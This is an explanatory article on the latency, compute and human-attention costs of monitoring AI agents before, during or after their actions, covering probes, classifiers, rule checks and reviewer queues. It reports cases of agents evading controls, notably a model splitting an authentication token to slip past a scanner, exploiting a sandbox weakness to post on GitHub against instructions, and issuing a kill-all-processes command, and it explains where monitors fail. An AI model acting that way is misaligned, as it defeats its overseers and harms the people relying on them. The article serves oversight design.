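# Latency budgets and the cost of explanation in real-time oversight of AI agents

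## Agents, monitors and the time a check takes

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by calling tools such as a shell, a browser or a payment service. It can use these tools to delete files, move money and send messages, so a mistake can do harm before anyone has read its output. Companies that run agents therefore use monitors. A monitor is any rule, model or person that examines an agent's actions and can flag or block them.

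A simple rule checks an action almost at once, a language model that reasons about the action may need seconds, and a person may need minutes. Writing out the reasons for a verdict usually takes more time. The central question is which checks and explanations must be ready before the action runs. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (2025) bases the need for monitoring during a task on how much is at stake, how easily someone can undo the action, and how much freedom the agent's design allows. Monitors can review a bad edit in a test folder later, but they usually need to check a bank transfer before it runs.

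### From request to result

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a failing login test and upload the fix. The language model inside the agent reads the request and proposes a tool call to open the test file. The software around the model runs the call and adds the file's contents to the text the model sees. The model then proposes another call, and the loop repeats. Later calls might search the web for the error message, edit two files, run the tests and push the change to a shared repository. The loop stops when the model produces an answer instead of a tool call.

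Real tasks vary widely in length. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded about 430,000 tool calls from the everyday work of 43 developers with two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A user's request led to 10.8 tool calls on average, but the median was 2, and 1% of requests led to 113 or more.

A monitor can check what the agent reads. In the login example, the web page about the error might contain planted instructions to send the developer's passwords to a stranger, an attack called prompt injection. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a probe that scans files, web pages and command output before they reach the agent, and adds a warning if something looks like an attempt to hijack it. A second monitor in the same product checks the action the agent proposes, such as the push to the shared repository, and allows or blocks it.

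OpenAI runs a monitor that reviews the transcripts of its own staff's coding agents after the agents have acted. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site, reported that lower latency could eventually let the monitor check actions before the agents take them.

Monitors also differ in the material they examine. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, lists a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an output), its written reasoning, its actions, and the messages agents send each other.

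### Latency budgets

A latency budget is the longest time a check may take before it delays the task too much or comes too late to prevent harm. *SARC* (2026), a framework for building rules into agent software, treats the time for one step as a plain sum:

step = model call + check before the tool call + tool call + check during it + check after it

Even short checks can add up to a long delay when they are repeated. If a task has 200 checked actions and each check takes half a second, the checks add 100 seconds. That is a long task by the standard of the *TraceLab* data, in which the median request has two tool calls. The same check would delay that request by one second, which the user would not notice.

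*StepGuard* (2026) reports how much time an agent's tasks spend on checks by a language model trained to judge the agent's steps one at a time. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for tool-using agents, each check took 0.6 seconds. Tasks averaged 4.22 checks, so checking took 2.53 seconds per task, or 7.24% of the total task time. Checking a longer task would take more seconds, but the percentage would stay about the same if the average step took equally long.

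Averages hide slow cases, so engineers describe delay with percentiles. The p50 is the delay that 50% of requests do not exceed, and the p99 is the delay that 99% do not exceed. Dean and Barroso's *The Tail at Scale* (2013) showed why the p99 matters so much in large web services. A server might usually answer in 10 milliseconds but take a full second one time in a hundred. If each request must wait for 100 such servers working in parallel, 63% of requests will take at least a second, because a request finishes only when the slowest server has answered.

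An agent's checks usually run one after another, so their delays add up. In 200 checks, about two should exceed the p99, and if slow checks occur independently, the chance of at least one is 87%. If each check takes half a second, 200 checks take 100 seconds, but if two of them take 10 seconds each, the total rises to 119 seconds. A user watching the screen will probably remember the two long pauses. Budgets therefore usually refer to the p99.

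Published designs disagree about how long a check should take. *SARC* holds that it should take about as long as the tool call or less, and always less than a call to the agent's model. This rules out asking a second language model whether an action is acceptable, which is the approach *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) takes. Its agent took 3.75 seconds per step and its monitor added 1.57 seconds, or about 42%, which the paper considers well within the budget of an interactive agent. *VIGIL* (2026), a system that turns the written rules in an agent's skills into checkable policies, accepts an overhead of 4 seconds because ordinary shell commands average 4 to 6 seconds and tasks run for minutes. That overhead hardly matters if it occurs once per task, but on each of 200 commands it would add more than 13 minutes. *VIGIL* can store its compiled policies for reuse, and the verification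 itself takes less than a second.

*SARC*'s limit looks too strict for coding agents. Zhu and colleagues found that only 4% of tool calls lasted longer than a minute, but those calls accounted for 85% of tool time. A one-second check adds little to a ten-minute test run but makes up nearly all the wait for a file read that takes a few milliseconds, so one budget for every action is a poor fit even within a single task. *SARC*'s limit makes more sense for fast agents. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) puts agent actions at roughly 100 milliseconds to several seconds each, and a monitor like Chen and colleagues' would take fifteen times as long as the fastest of these.

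The checks span a similar range. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) timed monitors for simulated robots over whole episodes. Rule matching alone took almost no time, monitors that made one call to a small trained model per check took 0.12 to 0.60 seconds, and those that called a language model for heavier reasoning took 7.6 to 22.8 seconds.

### Computation, delay and human attention

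A check can delay the agent and its user, and it uses computation that someone has to pay for even when it causes no delay. *StepGuard* generates about 195 tokens (the chunks of text that language models read and write) per check, or about 825 per task. Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, which is already expensive.

Human attention is the third resource a check uses, and adding hardware does not increase it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. Most of those prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the figure alone is weak evidence of inattention. Anthropic also tested 1,053 paid participants by replacing one permission prompt per session with a plainly dangerous command. They caught it 13.6% of the time, with the rate falling from about 17%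 early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic sells the automated alternative, and the testers had less to lose than real developers because they were not working on their own projects. Neither point explains the decline within a session very well, and attention seems to weaken as people review more prompts.

Designers can reduce delay by using more computation. *The Tail at Scale* describes "hedged requests", in which the system sends a request to a second server if the first has not answered after a short wait, then takes whichever answer comes first. In one Google test, this cut the 99.9th-percentile delay from 1,800 to 74 milliseconds with only 2% more requests. The method works when the delay comes from a busy machine, but if a monitor is slow because a case needs long reasoning, a second copy will be slow too.

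Chen and colleagues compared their monitor with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier that took 0.15 seconds to return only "safe" or "unsafe". Their own monitor took 1.57 seconds because it wrote about 78 tokens, including a reason and, when it referred the decision to a person, a question. Without a reason, a reviewer has to go through the whole case by hand. Over 200 actions, the written reasons would add 284 seconds of waiting, but they would save reviewers effort only on the few actions that reach a person. The test timed the models and not the reviewers, so it cannot show whether the saved effort justifies the delay.

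### Rare harm and false alarms

A monitor's recall is the share of harmful actions it catches, and its false negative rate is the share it misses. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless actions it flags or blocks. Because harmful actions are rare, most alarms can be false even when these rates look excellent.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. The monitor has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.4%.

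| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless actions | about 40 | about 9,950 | 9,990 |

The monitor catches 8 harmful actions and raises about 40 false alarms, so only about one flag in six is correct. Catching all 10 harmful actions would raise that only to one in five, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.04% would leave about 4 false alarms and raise it to about two in three. For the person reviewing flags, the false positive rate therefore matters far more than recall. The monitor also misses two harmful actions, which a reviewer who sees only flags won't find out about.

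The rates in the example are realistic. Anthropic tested its complete system on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and measured a false positive rate of 0.4%. Recall was 83% on real cases where the agent had overstepped what the user wanted, but there were only 52 such cases.

How often agents do harm is less certain. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives illustrative figures for OpenAI's internal use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what a command can reach. An automated reviewer examined the other 720 and denied 7, though a denied action was not necessarily harmful. The rate of serious misconduct is probably much lower than the ten in 10,000 used in the example. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI's after-the-fact monitor produced about 1,000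 moderate alerts in tens of millions of agent runs, and that many of those came from staff deliberately provoking the system. If only one action in 10,000 were harmful, about one in fifty flags from the monitor in the example would be correct.

The effect of a false alarm depends on whether it goes to a person or back to the agent. A person who spends two minutes on each of the 48 flags needs 96 minutes, 80 of them for harmless actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, a wrongly blocked action normally goes back to the agent, which looks for another approach, so the false alarm causes one retry and requires no human attention.

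### Who needs the explanation, and when

A blocked agent needs its explanation first, because it cannot choose a sensible next step without knowing which boundary it hit and what would be acceptable instead. OpenAI's documentation for Codex describes a reviewer that returns a rationale with its verdict, after which a denied agent must find a materially safer path or stop and ask the user. Trębacz and colleagues report that the agent found an acceptable solution in more than half of cases. An explanation of a sentence or two may be enough, and reading repeated explanations does not tire the agent.

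A human reviewer needs to see the proposed action, its likely effect, the reason for the flag and enough of the record to check that reason. If the agent is waiting, producing the explanation and reading it both add to the delay. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the median stretch of work in Claude Code, from when the agent starts until it stops, lasts about 45 seconds. A one-minute review would more than double that time. In the same study, a language model judged only 0.8% of tool calls to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The figure is rough because a model made the judgments, but it suggests that reviewers could reserve one-minute reviews for a small share of actions.

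The person affected may never have used the agent. They could be a customer whose refund a monitor has held back, or a colleague whose files the agent deleted. They need to know what happened in their own case, why, and how to have it corrected, but have little use for a technical account of the monitor. An explanation within hours or days may be soon enough, unless they urgently need the held payment, for example to pay rent.

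An auditor may have to reconstruct, months after an incident, what the agent did, what information the monitor had and who approved what. The analysis can wait until then, but the events have to be logged as they happen. OpenAI says in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* that security teams need telemetry (automatic records of activity) to explain an agent's behaviour. Many organisations may lack these records. In *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, Partnership on AI found that today's agent frameworks do not consistently produce the records that companies need to monitor their agents.

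## Checking an action before, during or after it runs

A monitor can check an agent's action before it runs, while it runs or once it has finished. Later checks delay the agent less, but they give a harmful action more time to do damage.

A synchronous check must finish before the action runs. Suppose the agent's model proposes a command that deletes a folder. The software around the model holds the command and sends it to the monitor, along with the user's request and perhaps the last few steps. The agent waits while the monitor decides whether to allow the command, block it or refer it to a person. Designers must also decide what the software does if the monitor crashes or takes too long. If the software runs the command anyway, anyone who can slow the monitor down can get past it. If the software refuses the command, a fault in the monitor stops every agent that depends on it.

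Some of the work around a synchronous check, such as logging, does not have to delay the action. *KONTOGRAPH* (Abolfadl, 2026) describes a system that screens simulated bank payments for money laundering, with a self-imposed p99 latency budget of 200 milliseconds. The system scores each payment while the payer waits, but it writes its log and sends its alerts separately, so a slow disk cannot hold up a payment. Its measured p99 over 2,000 payments was 8 milliseconds.

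A streaming check examines an output while the model is still writing it, and can cut it off. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens a second, and a monitor checks the text after every 50 tokens, taking 0.2 seconds each time. A harmful passage can then reach about 70 tokens before the monitor stops it, because the model can write up to 50 before the next check starts and 20 more during the check. A person watching the screen will have seen those tokens unless the software holds the text back until the monitor clears it.

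Tool calls suit streaming checks better, because the software cannot run a half-written command. The monitor can start reading a long script while the model is still writing it, so only the check of the last few lines delays the call. Stopping a command that is already running helps less, because a monitor that interrupts a deletion halfway saves only half the files.

A monitor can also follow a whole session and pause it between steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why the company built one for a model that works on its own for very long periods. In one session, a scanner blocked the model because its code contained an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and joined them again when the code ran, so the whole token never appeared in the code being scanned. Each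 step could look acceptable when checked alone.

The new monitor reads the whole sequence of actions. If it detects a possible attempt to work around a restriction, it pauses the session and alerts the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI replayed a small set of environments in which the model had misbehaved before, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI judged the misses low in severity. That seems too lenient for one of them, a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine, which did no damage only because it timed out.

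In asynchronous review, the monitor works while the agent carries on or after it has finished. OpenAI reviews its own staff's coding agents this way. The review may lead to an alert, a reversal of the action or only a record. An alert is useful if someone can still limit the damage, and a reversal usually depends on a backup made beforehand. A record can prevent the same failure from happening again. OpenAI, for example, turned the long-running model's failures into new tests.

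Partnership on AI recommends combining checks before actions, during them and across steps, because no single check catches every failure. Research proposals for controlling untrusted agents also divide monitoring by timing.

### How soon harm becomes permanent

The time available for a check depends mainly on how soon the harm becomes irreversible. Partnership on AI counts financial transactions, deleted or overwritten data and sent messages as irreversible, and actions in a test environment as reversible. Some actions are reversible only if an outside service allows the change to be undone.

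Designers can often move an action from one group to the other. The software can copy a folder before the agent deletes it, so that it can restore the folder later (this is called rollback), or hold each email in an outbox for 30 seconds. It can also let a coding agent edit a separate copy of the code and check only the step that merges the copy into the product. These measures give a monitor 30 seconds or a day for a check that would otherwise have to finish almost at once.

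Rollback cannot undo what other people have learned or done in the meantime. OpenAI told its long-running model to post some results only on its internal Slack. The results concerned a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and the contest's instructions asked for submissions on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

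In payments, the time for reversal has shrunk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) requires the money from an instant transfer in euros to be available in the recipient's account within ten seconds of the payer's bank receiving the order. If the payer's bank has no confirmation by then, it must immediately restore the payer's account. Euro-area banks have had to let customers both send and receive these transfers since October 2025.

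The automatic restoration applies only to transfers that fail, so it doesn't help when a fraudulent transfer succeeds. Abolfadl argues that the rule removed two things that money-laundering checks relied on: the overnight period when banks analysed payments in batches, and the settlement delay during which they could recall money. In its own text, the European Union warns only that the payer might be unable to recover the funds.

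A monitor like Chen and colleagues' could answer within ten seconds, unlike a person who needs a minute. The Regulation deals with this partly by moving checks earlier. The payer's bank must compare the recipient's name with the account number before the payer can authorise the transfer, and so before the ten seconds begin.

It also changes how banks look for people whose assets are frozen under EU sanctions. Banks used to screen both parties to each transfer, which produced very many flags, most of them wrong. They could not investigate a flag within the time limit, so they rejected the transfer. The European Union now requires banks to screen their customers at least once a day and to stop screening individual instant transfers for this purpose.

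Agent software could use the same method by vetting recipients, websites or software packages in advance, so that the check before an action becomes a quick lookup. This works when the danger comes from the recipient, website or package itself, but it won't catch a payment to a trusted supplier for ten times the correct amount.

Social media platforms usually publish first and moderate later. The harm from a post grows as more people see it, so even a delayed removal can prevent some of it. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured how long content stayed up before platforms removed it as illegal, using 2024 records from the EU's Transparency Database, to which platforms must report their moderation decisions.

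| Platform | Estimated average delay from posting to removal |
|---|---|
| TikTok | 6 days |
| Facebook | 31 days |
| Instagram | 87 days |
| Snapchat | 136 days |
| YouTube | 286 days |

The estimates are optimistic because the curve behind them gives little weight to the longest delays. They also combine very different cases. Copyright violations made up about 92% of YouTube's records and had an average delay of 276 days, compared with 12 days for hate speech.

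To estimate the effect of these delays, Truong and colleagues simulated a network of about 10,000 accounts. Removal within nine hours on average cut the spread of illegal content by 95% to 100%. With an average delay of one day, it cut views by only about 60%, and beyond 46 days it barely changed how much illegal content was in people's feeds. The exact thresholds depend on simplifications, such as the assumption that illegal posts are as appealing as legal ones, but the general pattern is plausible because posts tend to get most of their views early.

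Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, found an average delay of 3.9 days for content posted after the database opened on 25 September 2023, compared with 457.9 days for older content. The gap is weak evidence that platforms became faster, because the records came from ten days in late November 2023 and nothing in the newer group could have been online for much more than two months. The study also covered every kind of moderation, and Google Shopping supplied more than half of the records. The estimates from Truong and colleagues are a better guide to how long illegal posts stay online.

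Faster decisions by moderators would probably remove only a small part of the delay. Platforms report that they usually act within 24 hours of receiving a notice, so Truong and colleagues infer that much of the delay comes before anyone has spotted the post. A legal deadline that starts with the notice cannot shorten that period. An asynchronous monitor that read agents' transcripts once a night would have the same problem. Even a reviewer who answered every alert within a minute could still be most of a day late.

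Truong and colleagues suggest reducing the visibility of borderline posts until moderators decide. An agent's software could similarly cut off network access while a reviewer looks at a flag, which would let the agent continue with work that is easy to undo.

### A rule for choosing when to check

A simple inequality can help decide whether an action should wait for a check. It is a constructed illustration, with invented prices, and comes from no deployed system. Check the action before it runs if

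p · r · ΔH > c · τ + f · F

The left side is the average harm the check prevents. It is the product of the chance that the action is harmful (p), the monitor's recall (r), and the extra harm if review came later (ΔH). The right side is the loss the check causes. The check takes τ seconds, and each second of delay causes a loss of c. The monitor also wrongly blocks a share f of harmless actions, and each wrong block causes a loss of F.

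Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful and the monitor catches 80% of harmful actions. A developer's waiting time costs $72 an hour, or $0.02 a second, and the check takes two seconds, so the delay costs $0.04. The monitor also wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions. Each wrongful block costs $5, which adds an average of $0.02 per action. The check therefore costs $0.06 per action.

| Action | Extra harm if review comes later | Average harm prevented | Cost of the check | Decision |
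|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a folder with no backup | $50,000 | $4 | $0.06 | Check first |
| Deleting the same folder with a backup | $100 | $0.008 | $0.06 | Review later |
| Editing a file | $20 | $0.0016 | $0.06 | Review later |

At these prices, the check is worth its cost when later review would add more than $750 of harm. The backup changes the decision, even with the same command and monitor, because it reduces the extra harm from a late review.

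The value of p is the hardest to know, but a rough estimate is sometimes enough. Checking the deletion without a backup would still be justified if harmful actions were 60 times rarer, and checking the edit would not be justified even if they were 30 times more common.

Rare catastrophes are harder to handle. A one-in-100-million chance of losing $5 million is an expected loss of $0.04 after allowing for the monitor's recall, so the rule would leave the action for later review. A company that could not survive the loss should not follow the rule in this case. It also could not measure such a small chance. To be 95% confident that fewer than one action in 10,000 is harmful, it would have to examine about 30,000 independent actions and find none harmful. For one in 100 million, it would need about 300 million.

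The rule also treats p as fixed, while an attacker can choose which actions to use. If the company reviews file edits only afterwards, an attacker who plants instructions for the agent has a reason to do the damage through file edits. Judging actions one at a time also misses harm that comes from a sequence, as with the split authentication token. A designer could address both problems by using the rule only for routine actions and holding a short list of dangerous ones whatever the estimated probability.

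### How early monitors raise the alarm

The recall in the rule should count only harmful actions that a monitor catches in time. Most benchmarks give a monitor the same credit for an alarm at the moment of harm as for one at the end of the task. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that measures the difference.

The benchmark contains 9,429 simulated runs by coding agents, based on 127 patterns of real or documented incidents. Language models wrote the runs, which average about 13 steps. Each task in which the agent goes rogue, for example by stealing data or installing a hidden way back into the system, also has a version in which the agent does the job faithfully. Labels mark the step where each rogue run departs from its task. The monitor sees one proposed step at a time, before it runs, and only its first alarm counts.

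The main measure is the early intervention rate. For a window of k steps, it is

rogue runs with the first alarm between step s and step s + k ÷ all rogue runs with an alarm

where s is the step at which the agent goes rogue. The main results use k = 3. If an agent goes rogue at step 8, an alarm at steps 8 to 11 counts as early. An alarm at step 15 is too late, and an alarm at step 3 earns no credit because nothing had yet gone wrong.

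The intervention gap is the average number of steps from the departure to the alarm, with early alarms counted as negative. "Tokens saved" is the share of the text in the rogue part of the run that a timely alarm would stop the agent from carrying out.

The main test used 108 rogue runs and 108 faithful runs, built from incident patterns that the developers had not used to prepare the monitors.

| Monitor | Recall | Harmless runs flagged | Early intervention rate | Average gap in steps |
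|---|---|---|---|---|
| 847 text patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | 0.23 | −5.0 |
| 23 categories of behavioural rules | 24.1% | 25.0% | 0.08 | −5.3 |
| Language model (GPT-4.1-mini) | 95.4% | 5.6% | 0.89 | −0.4 |
| Text patterns, then the language model | 75.9% | 44.4% | 0.40 | −2.7 |

The text patterns caught most rogue runs, but their early intervention rate was about the same as that of an alarm at a random step (0.24). They usually raised the alarm about five steps too soon, on harmless code that matched a pattern. The language model's timely alarms saved 91% of the tokens in the rogue part of the run. Three security engineers agreed on joint answers for a sample of 100 rogue runs, and their early intervention rate was 0.92.

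The early intervention rate leaves out rogue runs that the monitor misses. Multiplying it by recall gives the share of all rogue runs that the monitor catches early, which is 85% for the language model and 20% for the text patterns.

The false alarm figures are for whole runs, so they look worse than per-step rates. If alarms were equally likely at every step, a 5.6% rate over 13-step runs would correspond to roughly 0.45% per step, close to the 0.4% that Anthropic measured on real tool calls. At 0.45% per step, about 60% of harmless 200-step runs would trigger at least one alarm. A monitor that ends the run at its first alarm would be unusable for long tasks, but one that blocks a single step and lets the agent try something else might be acceptable.

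Counting only the first alarm also puts noisy monitors at a disadvantage. Text patterns that flag step 3 by mistake might also flag the harmful command at step 8, and a system that blocks single steps would benefit from that second alarm. Felicia and colleagues conclude that pattern-based monitors as a class are unsuitable for real-time oversight, but their evidence covers only one broad set of patterns. A narrow rule that forbids deleting anything outside the project folder would probably raise far fewer false alarms.

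The results were also much less favourable to the language model on a larger set of 1,278 runs. Its early intervention rate was 0.59, against 0.26 for the text patterns, but its recall fell to 62%. It now flagged more harmless runs than the patterns did, 36.4% against 18.6%. Felicia and colleagues attribute this to the developers using the same incident templates to write the patterns. That can explain why the patterns did better, but it less clearly explains why the language model did so much worse. The language model intervened early more often than the patterns in both sets, but its false alarm rate was low only in the smaller one.

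The choice of a three-step window also matters. On the larger set, the language model's rate rose from 0.34 with a one-step window to 0.91 with a ten-step window. Ten steps may be soon enough to stop an agent mining cryptocurrency on a company's computers, but even one step later is too late if the agent is about to email a password to a stranger.

Slower checks had mixed results. When the language model saw the five previous steps as well as the current one, its early intervention rate rose from 0.52 to 0.59 and its delay from 510 to 710 milliseconds. With the entire history, the delay rose to 850 milliseconds and the rate fell back to 0.55. In a separate test, asking the model to write out its reasoning raised the delay from 320 to 890 milliseconds and the rate only from 0.59 to 0.61. On this evidence, a few steps of context are a better use of a tight latency budget than written reasoning.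 The longest runs had only 20 steps, though, so the benchmark can't show how much history a monitor needs when an agent works for days. Even within that range, the rate fell from 0.71 for runs of 3 to 8 steps to 0.47 for runs of 15 to 20.

### Waiting for a reviewer

An early alarm may still lead to a late decision if it has to wait for a person. Queueing theory gives a simple estimate for one reviewer who takes cases in order. If cases arrive at random at an average rate λ, and the reviewer can handle μ cases an hour with randomly varying review times, the average time from arrival to decision is

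1 / (μ − λ)

Suppose the reviewer can handle 60 cases an hour, or one a minute on average.

| Cases arriving per hour | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|
| 45 | 4 minutes |
| 57 | 20 minutes |
| 59 | 60 minutes |

Increasing the load by about a quarter, from 45 to 57 cases an hour, makes the wait five times as long. A reviewer needs spare time to catch up after a busy spell, and at 57 cases an hour there is almost none, so each backlog lasts much longer. At 60 or more, the queue grows without limit.

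Some cases wait far longer than average. Under the same assumptions, the 99th percentile is about 4.6 times the mean, or 18 minutes with 45 arrivals an hour and 92 minutes with 57. Real queues may be worse because alarms often come in bursts. For example, a single web page with planted instructions could set off alarms for many agents within a few minutes.

For a held action, this wait becomes part of the delay in the decision rule. At $0.02 a second, a 20-minute wait costs $24. Suppose one flag in six is correct, as in the earlier example of a monitor's false alarms, and the reviewer always decides correctly. Holding a flagged action is then worthwhile only if letting a correctly flagged action run would add more than $144 of harm. With a four-minute wait, the threshold falls to about $29. An overloaded queue therefore makes it reasonable to let more flagged actions run, which is a good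 reason to keep some of the reviewer's time free.

At 57 arrivals an hour, a second reviewer who shares the queue would cut the average time from 20 minutes to about 1.3. Reducing false alarms can achieve much of this without hiring anyone. If five in six flags are false, halving the false alarms leaves about 33 cases an hour and cuts the average time to just over two minutes.

A reviewer who takes held actions first can release waiting agents sooner, and can leave reports on finished, harmless-looking work until the queue is short. Some finished actions also belong near the front because the reviewer can still prevent harm. For example, if an agent has leaked a password that nobody has used yet, the reviewer can still cancel it.

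## What different kinds of monitor cost and catch

The kind of monitor largely determines how many actions reach a reviewer and how long each one waits before that. Slower monitors can judge cases that rules cannot describe, but they do not always catch more.

### Fixed rules and runtime verification

A fixed rule tests the fields of a proposed tool call. In *SARC*'s example, a company wants a manager to approve large purchases. The rule tests whether the tool is the one that creates purchase orders and whether the amount is at least €50,000. If so, the software holds the order for up to 600 seconds and refuses it if no manager answers in that time. *SARC* estimates that such a test takes from microseconds to a few milliseconds, or tens of milliseconds if it has to retrieve information first.

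Some violations appear only in a sequence of calls. Runtime verification handles these by comparing the record of an agent's calls with formal rules. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, tested this method on simulated customer-service agents, among others. One rule for an airline's agent is:

for every cancellation, an earlier call must have checked the same booking and found that none of its flights has departed

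When the agent proposes a cancellation, the monitor provisionally adds the call to the record and searches the record for the check that must come first. If it finds none, it blocks the cancellation and sends the agent the name of the missing check. The monitor uses an index of the tools each rule mentions to skip irrelevant rules. It can test some rules, such as one requiring the agent to read a file back after writing it, only at the end of a task.

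He and colleagues measured the agent's speed on airline tasks with and without the monitor. The median step took about 1 second with it and 2.5 seconds without it, and the longest steps took about 9 seconds with it and 15 without. They attribute the speedup to early blocking, which spares the agent long attempts to recover from its mistakes. The figures don't isolate the time for one check, but they do show that the checks add very little compared with the agent's own delay. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, report that a similar monitor takes microseconds per event.

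The complete Soteria system is slower than its monitor because a language model first writes a plan, which a theorem prover checks against the rules. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, planning took a median of 0.53 seconds per turn of conversation, but the 99th percentile was almost 8 seconds. The average airline task cost $0.125, compared with $0.031 for the same agent without safeguards. On tasks that began with a single request and needed only one plan, the cost fell from $0.045 to $0.033.

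People also have to write the rules. For each of three sets of tasks, He et al. spent a few hours checking 24 to 41 formulas that a language model had helped draft. They later found errors and omissions while auditing their results.

Rules miss anything the people who wrote them did not foresee, and they handle free text badly. Kekatos and colleagues describe an agent that plans medical evacuations. It obtains protected medical status for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, changes the cargo list and sends the aircraft. Each call is acceptable alone. The cargo field still contains the word "cargo", and only the written description mentions ammunition, which a protected medical aircraft must not carry. In their simulations, monitors for location, timing and text stopped every attack when combined, but any one or two of them let a substantial share through.

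### Activation probes

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the activations a language model computes for each token, layer by layer. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations for a token, and w is a list of weights of the same length. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds the results and adds a constant, b. The function σ turns the total into a score between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 0.5, and a total of 3 gives about 0.95. Developers fit w and b to examples they have labelled harmful or harmless.

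Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, an Anthropic paper on blocking misuse, calculated the cost of a probe that reads every layer of Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. The probe needs one multiplication and one addition for each activation. For L layers of d activations each, that makes

2 × L × d = 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A separate monitor must process the text itself, which takes about two operations per token for each of its parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model). Even the small Gemma 3 4B therefore needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many as the probe.

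This calculation uses the wrong dimensions for Gemma 3 27B. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) lists 46 layers for the older Gemma 2 27B. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers with 5,376 activations each, so the probe would need about 667,000 operations. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) is consistent with that width, since it counts 1,416 million embedding parameters, or about 5,400 for each of the roughly 262,000 tokens in the vocabulary. It also supports the figure of 8 billion, since it counts about 3.9 billion language parameters in the 4B model. The corrected ratio is about 12,000, which is the same order of magnitude as before.

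A probe also adds almost no delay, because the agent's model computes the activations anyway. But only someone with access to those activations can use one, so a company that rents a model over the internet usually has to rely on the provider.

Long inputs are a serious weakness of simple probes. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, where ordinary code surrounded the harmful request.

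A linear probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of these attacks. Suppose 50 harmful tokens score 10 each and 950,000 harmless tokens score −1. The average is about −0.999, almost the same as the −1 a harmless prompt would get. Taking the highest point of a moving average finds the attack, but it can also cause more false alarms on long harmless prompts, since a high score anywhere in a million tokens is enough to trigger one.

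Kramár and colleagues chose a probe that scores windows of ten tokens. It gives more weight to tokens it has learned to treat as relevant, then uses the score of the most suspicious window. The table compares it with other probes and with Gemini models given written instructions to judge the prompt.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
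| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe over the whole prompt | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Probe with ten-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 55.4% | 0.2% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

The window probe missed fewer long attacks than Gemini 2.5 Flash and cost less than one ten-thousandth as much. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts worked slightly better, but made training 22 times as expensive.

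The probe did much worse on the disguised attacks, in which a language model had hidden the request inside a story, and missed twice as many of them as Flash did. Kramár and colleagues write in places that their best probes outperform language models, but their combined error measure does not support this. Flash scored 2.04% and the window probe 2.64%, where lower is better, although the margins of error were wide. It would be fairer to say that the probe is comparable on most inputs and vastly cheaper, which was good enough for Google to use probes in its public Gemini products.

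The tests covered what users typed, not what agents did. The results are still relevant to agents because agent sessions often produce very long inputs with a few dangerous lines.

### Small trained classifiers

A small trained classifier is a separate language model trained on labelled examples to return a score or category. Unlike a probe, it can monitor an agent without access to the agent's internals. It needs more computation than a probe because it has to process all the text itself, but it usually answers in well under a second, as Llama Guard 3 did in the test by Chen and colleagues.

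In 2025, Anthropic compared such classifiers with monitors that reuse the main model's computation and so need less of their own. For *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained both kinds on about 70,000 prompts, half of them attempts to obtain information about biological weapons. The separate classifiers used between 0.6% and 25% as much computation as the main model.

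A probe that took the highest moving average performed better than the 2% classifier and worse than the 9% one. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest classifier. The best trade-off between performance and compute came from retraining a copy of the main model's final layer as a classifier and reusing everything before it. This performed about as well as the 25% classifier, with an illustrative compute overhead of 4.25%. Retraining up to 16 layers did not clearly improve performance, probably because the earlier layers had already extracted most of what the classifier needed. Anthropic kept the model's design secret, so the compute figures for the probes and the retrained layer are only rough.

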